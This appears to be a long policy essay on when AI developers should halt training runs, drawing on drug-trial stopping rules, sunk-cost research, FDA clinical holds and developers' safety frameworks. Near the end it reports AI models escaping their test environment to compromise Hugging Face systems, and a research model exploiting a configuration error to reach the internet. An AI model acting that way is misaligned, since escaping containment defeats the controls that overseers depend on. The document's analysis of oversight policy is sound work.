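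The projection assumes that the next stretch of training is as long as the previous ones and brings the same gain, and that testers use the same tools and effort. If the gain fell to four points, the projected score would be 42% with an upper bound of 48%, and training could continue. If the model suddenly learned to link steps that it could previously do only one at a time, the score could jump well past 52%. As with conditional power in a drug trial, the developer should write down the assumed trend before it sees the first score.

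The 52% upper bound is also too low, because it was calculated as if the 46% forecast were exact. The forecast comes from a line drawn through three noisy scores. If their errors are independent, the line has a standard error of about five points at the next checkpoint, so the upper bound for the model's true success rate is nearer 54%. On the same assumptions, the true rate has about a 22% chance of being over 50% at that checkpoint. So the rule halts a run that will probably still be under the threshold, and whether that is sensible depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

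None of this allows for the elicitation gap. If testers think better tools could add ten points to the model's score, they should lower the stopping line from 50% to 40%. The rule based on the current score would then halt the run at the third checkpoint, and the rule based on the projected score would halt it at the second.

#### Anthropic's projection of November 2026

Anthropic recently used a projection to assess one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI roughly doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company stated, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos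 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

Looking ahead made sense because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, when the threshold was 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

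A forecast is harder to check than a score. Anthropic had METR leave out its forecasts for future models as confidential, so readers know that the company expects to cross the threshold but not when or by how much. At this threshold, the policy commits Anthropic to more security research, thorough records of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. An early warning is useful for all of these, but the threshold is not a stopping criterion because the policy doesn't require a halt there.

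### Who should have to prove what

A criterion also has to cover inconclusive results. The developer can continue unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or halt unless someone shows that it is safe enough. These defaults lead to different decisions only when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is across the wide range that Anthropic describes for biology.

Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the sponsor, which must show that a drug works and is acceptably safe before selling it. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, which it restricted because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also requires staff to show that an alarm is false to continue.

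How much proof to demand depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that continuing would take the model over the threshold, *M* the cost of missing that, and *F* the cost of halting unnecessarily. Halting is the better choice if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

In the example above, *p* was about 22%, so the developer should halt if a miss would be more than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. If *p* were only 1%, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad.

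An unnecessary halt usually does more damage to a drug trial than to a training run, because the sponsor may be unable to restart the trial. For a developer, *F* is mainly the delay and the idle chips, plus any progress rivals make in the meantime. But a missed danger can be worse in AI, because it may hurt people who never agreed to the risk and because the developer cannot get back stolen weights.

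Both differences are reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. Another reason is that it has the model, the test results and the staff who know how the model was trained, while outsiders would have to prove danger from whatever the developer lets them see.

However, if developers had to prove safety completely, they might never be able to continue. Anthropic, for example, would have to halt training until it could make a strong case that biological risk is low. It chose instead to apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution and carry on. That is reasonable if the safeguards would contain the danger even under the worrying interpretation of the tests. A good criterion can therefore require stricter security when developers can't rule out a danger, and a halt to training when their safeguards also wouldn't contain it.

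### What developers have promised

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. It also committed the company to temporarily pause training if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the promise in the same way and says it also covered deployment.

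The promise was incomplete as a criterion. Anthropic had defined the early levels in detail but left the later ones mostly blank, planning to fill them in as it learned more. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. That is a fair practical point, but the change meant that nobody outside the company could say in advance which result would stop a run.

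In May 2024, between those two versions, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments had no legal force, and each company chose its own thresholds, but they led many companies to publish frameworks.

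#### Anthropic's change in 2026

Several outlets reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger and quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The reports are correct that Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise. The third version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

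Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

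These promises don't cover the situation that worried people most, in which a careless rival is close behind. They also put the burden of proof on the case for delaying, because neither promise applies if Anthropic isn't sure how far ahead it is or how careful its competitors are. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell.

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because careless developers would then set the pace. This could be true, though how much rivals actually affect each other's decisions is a separate question. But the argument applies equally to promises made in 2023 and in 2026, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Anthropic also concedes that the old policy worked in one important way, by pushing the company to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons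 at a reasonable cost.

An April 2026 revision states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In November, it used that freedom to delay its next frontier model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the delay could go on longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". So a company without a binding rule can still stop. But "satisfied" has no measurement or threshold attached, so nobody outside Anthropic will be able to tell whether it has met its own standard.

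#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 framework promises more directly that if a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level, so it leaves room for a rule based on forecasts.

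The promise has two weaknesses. Under this wording, OpenAI only has to specify adequate safeguards to end the halt, though another part of the framework requires it to have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so it could change the rule shortly before having to follow it.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. This is better designed than a general exemption for competition, because OpenAI can lower its requirements only after a rival has released such a model.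 But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and if several developers lower their standards in turn, those standards could still end up much lower.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels and recommends a security level for each. Its language on halting is weaker than OpenAI's. If available safeguards are inadequate, the company's response *may* include pausing development. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind declined to set explicit criteria for acceptable risk for its misalignment thresholds, calling them exploratory.

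### How one study graded the promises

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether the developer had a clear policy to pause development when it couldn't meet its own safeguard requirements, and no developer scored more than 50% on it.

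| Developer | Score for halting policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | Doesn't cover withdrawing a released model |
| Anthropic, before the 2026 rewrite | 50% | Vaguer about released models than about training |
| Meta | 50% | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the harm |
| xAI | 50% | Says only that it "may" shut a system down |
| Eight others, including Google DeepMind | 25% or less | No clear, binding commitment to halt |

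A score of 50% is a judgement about how much of an ideal commitment appears in a document, not an estimate of how often a developer would halt a dangerous run. The scale is coarse, since xAI's heavily hedged "may" received the same mark as OpenAI's "halt further development". The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and used an earlier framework as their ideal. Another organisation could have weighted the criteria differently. The researchers acknowledge that a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

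Most of the 12 developers have written down who will decide whether to develop or release a model, but not what result would require them to decide against it. Ten scored 50% or higher for explaining how they make these decisions. But eight scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds, and none scored more than 10% for quantifying how well their safeguards must work.

Anthropic's 50% score is out of date because the study graded a commitment that the company has since replaced with conditional ones. Today the company would probably score lower on halting, but it might score higher in other areas because its new policy adds regular public risk reports and some outside review.

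### Changing a rule without defeating it

Fixed rules can fail in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Anthropic originally scheduled tests every three months, which led staff to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so the company had a sensible reason to extend the interval to six months. Biogen, by contrast, kept its futility rule for the aducanumab trials after changing the dose, even though the rule no longer suited them.

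Developers should be able to amend stopping criteria if each amendment is dated, explained, and made before the result it could affect. Biogen could have amended its stopping rule along with the dose in 2017, long before anyone at the company had seen how the treatment groups compared, and nobody could have accused it of changing the rule to suit the results.

Seeing the result is harder to avoid in AI, because there is usually no blinding. In the hacking example, the developer knows after three checkpoints that the score is rising by eight points each time. If it then raises the threshold from 50% to 60%, the change technically comes before the fourth result, but that result is already easy to predict.

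It would help if developers applied any change that loosens a criterion only to runs that have not yet started, and any change that tighten one immediately. But a bad rule might then hold up a safe run for weeks. If the test itself is faulty, someone outside the training team could confirm the fault and allow a retest. A stopping criterion sets the point at which a developer must stop, but the developer can always stop earlier for a danger the criterion doesn't mention.

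Anthropic already does some of this. Its board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and the company must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. It also keeps an archive of former safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, lists a goal for finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards with the date it was set (19 February 2026), its target date (1 January 2027) and the date Anthropic says it met the goal (6 October 2026), so readers can see that the company didn't quietly move the target.

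But Anthropic's procedure doesn't restrict when it may make a change. In May 2025 the company narrowed its security standard for more capable models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The change was public and dated, and it may have been justified, but the company made it just before applying the standard to a model for the first time that same month.

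California law has the same gap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. A developer could see a worrying score, raise its threshold the next day, publish its reasons 30 days later, and still comply with that provision.

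## Sunk costs and the reluctance to stop

Developers are likely to be most tempted to loosen a stopping criterion late in a training run, when they have already spent most of the budget. That spending is a *sunk cost*, meaning money, time or effort that nobody can recover. Because it is the same whether the developer stops or continues, the decision should depend only on future costs and benefits, including harm to other people.

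*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates the error with two friends who have tickets to a football game when a blizzard starts. The friend who won his ticket in a contest wants to stay at home, but the one who paid $12 insists on going so as not to waste the money, even though he won't get it back either way.

The sunk cost effect can occur even when nothing has gone wrong with a project. *Escalation of commitment* requires a failing project, which people continue or expand because of what they have already put into it, sometimes including their reputation if they chose it. Over-optimism is a mistake about the future. A manager who thinks a drug has a 60% chance of working when the real chance is 20% may continue even if she ignores every dollar already spent. Better forecasts would help her, but not a colleague who knows the odds are poor and can't bear to write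 off the money.

Reluctance to abandon past spending and excessive optimism about a project can reinforce each other. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that an aircraft project would succeed financially. The average estimate was 41 when the company had already invested in the plane and 34 when it had not. The experiment could not show whether optimism made people want to continue or whether they became optimistic to justify continuing.

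### The original experiments

Barry Staw published the first well-known experiment on escalation in 1976. He had 240 undergraduates make investment decisions for an imaginary company. The company first gave $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions. Half the participants made that choice themselves, and the others read that someone else had made it. Participants then saw five years of results, which showed half of them that the chosen division had done well and the other half that it had done badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

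*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that participants who had chosen the division themselves gave it 64.8% of the new money after bad results and 46.0% after good ones. The difference was smaller among participants who had not made the first choice. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing project partly to justify their own earlier decision.

To study the effect of past spending, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the money. In a version where the company had not yet started work, only 10 of 60 (17%) would have spent $1 million on such a plane.

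This comparison isn't quite fair, because $1 million buys a $10 million plane in one story and a $1 million plane in the other. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked another group about starting a $10 million plane from nothing, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But this group had to spend ten times as much as the people finishing a plane, so neither comparison offers the same plane for the same remaining cost. Some of the students who chose to finish may therefore have been responding to a better deal. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rival's plane was superior in every version.

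In the theatre experiment, which used real money, the first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. After excluding six people who had come as couples, Arkes and Blumer counted the tickets each buyer used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season.

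This experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. A $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did, even though it left people with a much smaller sunk cost.

### How well the findings have held up

In pooled results from 98 measured effects of sunk costs, people were on average more likely to continue after they had invested, though the size of the effect depended on the kind of decision. Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of escalation research found that people tended to escalate more when they had sunk costs or were responsible for the original decision. A meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if journals mostly published the experiments that found it.

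Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment give more reason to doubt the effect. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, using decisions about advertising and product design instead of research spending. All the students had made the first decision themselves, so the effect should have been at its strongest. On average, they put 54.1% of the new money into their original choice after bad results and 55.2% after good ones.

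Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) followed Staw's original study more closely, using his materials in Polish translation, and analysed 365 people. Participants invested more in successful products, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. The researchers had dropped a step in which Staw's participants explained their first choice in writing, which might have strengthened their commitment. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and still found no escalation. The newest preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's findings.

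Armstrong and colleagues also point out that participants in Staw's original experiment had too little information to work out which division would give the better return, so either choice was defensible. The finding that people invested differently after bad news therefore does not show that they invested badly.

The sunk cost effect is better supported than the effect of personal responsibility, but it isn't universal. *Economics and Business Review* cites evidence of it in auctions where bidders pay even if they lose. It also cites an experiment in which the same participants showed the usual effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse in a task where they had to act. People sometimes give up too early because of what they have spent. So it is reasonable to expect sunk costs to influence some decisions about drugs or training runs, but the 85% and 17% from the aircraft story are a poor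 guide to how often.

### What is known about drug companies

In 2013, Michael Ringel and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group introduced the terms *truth-seeking* and *progression-seeking* to describe drug development teams. A truth-seeking team tries to find out whether a drug works and accepts a negative answer. A progression-seeking team tries to get the drug into the next phase, so it prefers studies the drug is likely to pass and explains away bad results. They argued that good scientific judgement, including a truth-seeking culture, mattered more for research productivity than a company's size.

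Even people who reason correctly about sunk costs can be progression-seeking. If a company promotes people for moving drugs forward, pushing a weak drug into Phase III can be a sensible career move. Unwin and colleagues write that project leaders are rewarded for how fast their compounds advance, and that investors care more about enrolment and timelines than about biological insight. In a 2015 commentary, Richard Peck and colleagues attributed the difficulty of terminating failing projects to both psychological biases and the way companies organise and reward their work.

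These accounts are plausible and come from people who know the industry, but they are mostly expert opinion. Ringel and colleagues compared companies, so the cause and effect could also be reversed. A productive company may find it easier to drop a weak drug because it has better ones to work on, while a firm with a single product may have no alternative. An outsider also can't easily tell whether a failed project continued because of sunk costs or because the team honestly judged it worth the risk.

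Better evidence is hard to get. Kramer, Bode and Bass (2024), in *Why CEOs need advanced education and training for optimizing decisions*, write that companies obscure the real reasons for failures to protect their image. They also say that executives with the power to end a project often come from marketing, business or finance. An executive who doesn't understand the science could stop a good project as easily as continue a bad one.

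When a drug fails in its intended disease, Kramer and colleagues want researchers to look for another use, partly so that the people and animals who received it were not used in vain. This argument is easy to mistake for the sunk cost error. Nothing done later can change what those participants went through, but the trial data still exist and may make a study in another disease cheaper or more likely to succeed. That future benefit is a good reason to continue if it is large enough.

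### When it makes sense to continue

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue that people who seem to let sunk costs influence their decisions are often behaving rationally, because past spending may reveal something about the future, affect their reputation or limit what they can afford to do next.

Suppose a Phase III trial costs $100 million in total, and bad news cuts the expected value of completing it to $50 million. The company should stop if $90 million remains to be paid but finish if only $40 million remains, even though it would never start the same trial today. Managers can ask whether they would pay the remaining $40 million if they were given the partly finished trial for free. Whether they would start the trial now is the wrong question, unless the imagined new trial also begins with everything the old one has produced.

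Continuing can also produce information that is useful even if the project fails, like the complete results Biogen gave up when it stopped its aducanumab trials. A developer might similarly learn from a full training run how a new method works at large scale. This is a weaker reason to continue when the developer could learn the same thing more cheaply, for example from a smaller run or from tests on the existing checkpoint.

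Reputation is harder to judge. A company that often abandons joint projects may struggle to find partners, so finishing a poor one can be worthwhile. But a manager who continues only to avoid admitting a mistake harms the company to protect his own reputation. Reputation can also favour stopping. If an AI developer has published stopping criteria and outsiders see it halt when they are met, they have more reason to trust its other promises.

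Financial limits matter too. A company that has spent most of its money on one drug may be unable to afford to develop a better one. It can't recover the money whatever it decides, but losing the alternative changes which decision is best.

All of these arguments are about what will happen after the decision. If a team's case for continuing depends on the amount already spent, the team is making the sunk cost error.

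### What a two-week pause costs

Nobody has published a direct study of whether sunk costs lead AI developers to continue training runs. OpenAI's two-week halt to RL in August 2026 shows that a developer can interrupt expensive work, but outsiders can't see the runs that a company should have interrupted but didn't.

Suppose a run takes 100 days and costs $100 million. Each day the developer pays $0.8 million to rent chips and $0.2 million for electricity and other running costs. On day 60 a test suggests that the model may be dangerous, and staff want to pause for 14 days to investigate. The developer can cancel the rental if it abandons the run, but has to keep paying for it during a pause.

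| Item | Amount | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | $60 million | None, because it is gone either way |
| Money still to be spent on training | $40 million | Postponed |
| Rent for idle chips | $11.2 million if none do other work | Lost |
| Saved checkpoint | Spares the developer from repeating $60 million of training | Kept, but someone must guard it |

A manager who feels that the pause puts $60 million at risk is overstating its direct cost more than fivefold. If three-quarters of the chips can run other experiments or serve customers during the pause, and that work is worth the rent on those chips, the direct cost falls to $2.8 million.

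Whether it is worth even that depends on what staff might learn. Assume that the finished model will be worth $150 million if it is safe and nothing if it isn't, that there is a 10% chance it is unsafe, and that two weeks of testing will settle the question. In millions of dollars, the expected values from day 60 are:

Continue without testing: 0.9 × 150 − 40 = 95

Pause with all chips idle: 0.9 × (150 − 40) − 11.2 = 87.8

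Pause with three-quarters of the chips in use: 0.9 × (150 − 40) − 2.8 = 96.2

None of these calculations include the $60 million already spent. If most of the chips stay in use during the pause, its expected savings cover its cost even without counting the harm an unsafe model could do, because there is a 10% chance that pausing saves the remaining $40 million. If every chip is idle, pausing costs $7.2 million more than continuing, so it is worthwhile if finishing an unsafe model would cause more than $72 million of harm on average.

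A late launch can cost more than idle chips do. If each day of delay costs $1 million in profit, the developer loses another $14 million if the model is safe. Even with most of the chips in use, the pause then makes sense only if the average harm would exceed $114 million. The developer is right to count the lost profit because it is a future cost. Real tests also leave some doubt, which makes the pause less valuable than in this example.

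The checkpoint also loses value over time. If training methods improve, a new run may reach the same level for less than $60 million, so a year's pause could make the old checkpoint hardly worth resuming. The loss over two weeks is likely to be small. If the tests find a serious problem that began after day 40, staff could return to the checkpoint from that day and repeat only 20 days of training.

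Some future costs are sunk as well. If the developer had signed a rental contract it could not cancel, it would owe $32 million of the remaining $40 million whether or not training continued. Stopping would then save only $8 million, plus whatever the developer could earn by using the chips elsewhere. A developer can therefore make it harder to stop later by signing such a contract before the run begins. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who recommended doing this deliberately, by starting construction on new plants before opponents had time to challenge their licences.

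A pause may feel more wasteful than it is because people can see idle chips but not an accident that was avoided. Arkes and Blumer thought that people honour sunk costs mainly to avoid appearing wasteful. In one of their stories, a company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent printing press for $10,000. Of the students who read that the company had just bought new trucks, 77% would buy the press, compared with 53% of those who read that it had just bought another press. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* tested three of Arkes's later experiments on waste and replicated two.

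Correcting these feelings would not remove the pressure to finish. At the start of the run in the example, a safe model would earn $50 million after training costs. By day 60, finishing the same model would earn $110 million after the remaining costs, because only $40 million is left to pay. Even a developer that makes no psychological error will therefore become keener to continue as the run goes on. The danger doesn't shrink along with the remaining costs, and the model may be at its most capable in the last weeks.

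### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Teaching people about sunk costs is probably not enough. Arkes and Blumer gave a question about two ski trips to students who had covered the concept that semester in their textbook and lectures. The students had to imagine that they had paid $100 for one trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more, and that they could go on only one. About 33% chose the more expensive trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics.

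#### Different people at each stage

If people continue a project to justify their own earlier decisions, someone else should decide whether to stop it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this idea in a working organisation in 1989 and found conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions for the Management*). The setting was more realistic than a student experiment, but they studied only one organisation, and Armstrong and colleagues cite the same study as finding no escalation bias.

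A new decision-maker can also favour the existing project. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had not made the original decision but favoured the chosen project reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Responsibility had no further effect once the researchers took preferences into account. When Arkes and Blumer described the unfinished plane as another company's project, 64% of students still wanted to finish it. That is below the 85% among students who imagined running the company, but far above the 5% who would start such a plane.

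An AI developer should therefore let someone who has no stake in a training run, and did not argue for it, decide whether to stop it. Passing the decision from the head of training to a colleague who has been looking forward to the model would help little. Lilly's Chorus unit divides work similarly, leaving the late trials to other teams.

#### Budgets and targets fixed in advance

A budget makes people notice how much they are spending, but it can make them stop at the wrong time. In experiments published in 1995, Chip Heath found that people who had set a budget tended to quit once they had exceeded it, even when the next payment would have been worthwhile. A budget counts past spending, so a developer that stops a training run solely because it has used up its $100 million budget is also basing the decision on sunk costs.

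Targets tied to results avoid this problem. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several remedies in 1992 and found less escalation when participants had set minimum results in advance and would have to change course if they missed them. A stopping criterion works the same way. A developer could release the computing budget in parts, with each part depending on the latest test results. Each release would be a go or stop decision, and the unspent money would remain available for other work.

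#### Rewards for a well-founded stop

Simonson and Staw also found that people escalated less when they expected others to judge how they had made the decision, and tended to escalate more when they expected to be judged on how it turned out. Making failure less threatening also reduced escalation. These results suggest that companies should protect or reward a manager who stops a project for good reasons, even if a rival later succeeds with something similar.

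The evidence for this has since weakened. A close replication of the accountability experiment found no effect, and neither did a second attempt with a larger sample and stronger accountability. Simonson and Staw also did not test bonuses for stopping. Such bonuses may still be worth trying, since drug companies already reward people for advancing projects. But a company would have to reward the quality of the reasoning behind a decision, because paying for each termination would encourage people to drop good projects.

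#### Planning when to think again

Another approach is to decide in advance when to reconsider. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which some participants were asked to form an if-then plan to deliberate at a critical moment. One experiment used a standard escalation task and the other two were based on poker. In all three, people with such a plan were less likely to stick with a failing course after new information arrived.

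A developer could adopt such a plan with little effort. Before a run starts, its managers could agree that if a dangerous-capability score rises faster than forecast, they will spend a day examining the case for stopping before they approve more training. The experiments tested individuals making small decisions, so a committee that has already spent $60 million may find the plan harder to keep.

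## Pausing, and what must be shown before restarting

After a company halts a trial or a training run, someone has to decide when it may restart. The pressure to continue remains, because rivals keep working and idle chips still cost money. If nobody has set conditions for restarting, the halt may end because people run out of patience. A *hold* is a halt that comes with such conditions.

### How a clinical hold works

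The FDA can impose a hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way, according to the agency's *IND Application Procedures*. A sponsor files an IND, or investigational new drug application, before it first tests a drug in people. A full hold stops all clinical work under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of it. For example, the FDA might forbid the highest dose and let the rest of the trial continue.

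When the FDA suspends a running trial, the sponsor may not start new participants on the drug. Under an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the sponsor should also take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The exception exists because stopping a treatment suddenly can be more dangerous than continuing it.

The main ground for a hold is that a trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) also lets the FDA impose a hold if the information given to the trial's doctors is misleading or seriously incomplete. In Phases II and III, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its aims.

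The FDA made these grounds broad on purpose. When it issued the rule in 1987, the agency explained that a problem not on the list could still justify a hold if it put people at unreasonable and significant risk. Several commenters asked for more procedural safeguards and a better way to appeal. Their concern was fair, since "unreasonable" leaves a great deal to the regulator's judgement.

The procedure for a clinical hold is much more exact than the grounds for one. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the matter by talking to the sponsor. In the experience of FDA staff, discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate monitoring of patients. If discussion fails, the FDA can impose the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The sponsor then sends a *complete response*, which must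 address every issue the FDA raised. The FDA has 30 calendar days from receiving it to reply in writing, and must give reasons if it keeps the hold.

If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped. This reverses the rule for a first application, where a sponsor may begin if it hears nothing for 30 days. The difference makes sense because the FDA has already found a problem when it imposes a hold, and the sponsor has to show that the problem has been fixed.

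A hold can last months even if everyone is prompt. If the FDA takes 30 days to explain the hold in writing, the sponsor takes 60 to respond and the FDA takes another 30 to reply, the trial loses four months. The FDA normally keeps applications confidential, so outsiders tend to learn about a hold only if the company announces it, and they have to trust that the FDA has checked that the problem was fixed.

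### One illness and several restart dates

In September 2020, AstraZeneca was testing a COVID-19 vaccine developed with the University of Oxford. Trials were under way in Britain, Brazil and South Africa, and a Phase III trial of about 30,000 people had just begun recruiting in the United States. On 6 September the company paused vaccinations worldwide because a woman who had received the vaccine in the British trial developed severe neurological symptoms.

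AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told investors that her symptoms were consistent with transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, according to KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Vaccine Trial Resumes In UK After Weeklong Pause*. The company denied having confirmed this diagnosis. The pause was the second known one in the programme. In July another participant had been found to have multiple sclerosis, which reviewers judged unrelated to the vaccine.

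Independent safety committees and national regulators then reviewed the data (FDAnews, *AstraZeneca Resumes Phase 3 COVID-19 Vaccine Trial in UK*). Britain's regulator agreed that the trial could safely resume, and vaccinations restarted there on 12 September, after six days. Brazil restarted the same day (Science News, *Here's what pausing the AstraZeneca-Oxford coronavirus vaccine trial really means*). The FDA did not authorise a restart until 22 October, 40 days after Britain's restart. It first reviewed all the safety data from around the world (Fox, 2020, *AstraZeneca will resume its Covid-19 vaccine trial in the US*).

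It is hard to say which regulator was right. The FDA may have seen less harm in waiting because the American trial had barely begun, so few volunteers were between doses. But a longer wait also delayed evidence about a vaccine during a pandemic. Nobody outside the reviews could compare the two decisions properly, because AstraZeneca withheld the patient's medical details to protect her privacy.

One case can rarely settle whether a vaccine caused an illness. Suppose an illness normally affects four people in a million each year. Among 10,000 vaccinated people followed for three months, the expected number of cases is 0.01, so a single case looks alarming. But the company would have paused for many other illnesses too. If its list included 50 equally rare illnesses, the chance of seeing at least one case by coincidence would be about 39%. If regulators insisted on proof that the vaccine was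 harmless, they would keep many good trials stopped indefinitely. They can instead ask for a careful look at the case, a search for similar ones and closer monitoring after the restart.

The pause caused AstraZeneca's shares to fall sharply, although pauses in drug trials are common, according to PBS's *Oxford and AstraZeneca resume coronavirus vaccine trial*. Health officials and outside experts praised the pause as a sign that the safety process was working.

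### OpenAI's halts in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). One reason was that its models had escaped their test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not involved in that breach, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

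The announcement covered four halts, which had different conditions for restarting:

| What OpenAI halted | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Staff checked each piece of work individually |
| RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks of strengthening and attacking its own research systems, and wider monitoring |
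| Much of the work on Astra and other cyber models | Staff move it to systems that meet the strictest security rules |
| The largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and tests provide more evidence that the model behaves well and the safeguards work |

OpenAI's pause is more like a set of partial clinical holds than a general stop. The company let Astra work continue if it already met the new security rules, and it moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. The FDA makes a similar exception when it lets patients stay on a drug for their own safety.

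OpenAI's 2025 framework had committed it to pause development of a model at the Critical level, as Fortune notes. The restrictions on Astra followed from this rule, but OpenAI had no written criterion for its pause of RL on less capable models.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true of the package as a whole, but the breach clearly prompted at least some of the measures, since OpenAI's own account dates the first of the four halts to immediately after the incident.

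The condition for the largest run is the weakest of the four. "More evidence of alignment" could mean one good test result or a year of good results, and the announcement doesn't specify a test or who will judge the evidence. No clear public record shows whether the run later went ahead.

OpenAI reported that the measures were very costly and delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing power is still needed after training resumes.

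### The second pause

OpenAI halted training again a month later. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the public API continued as normal.

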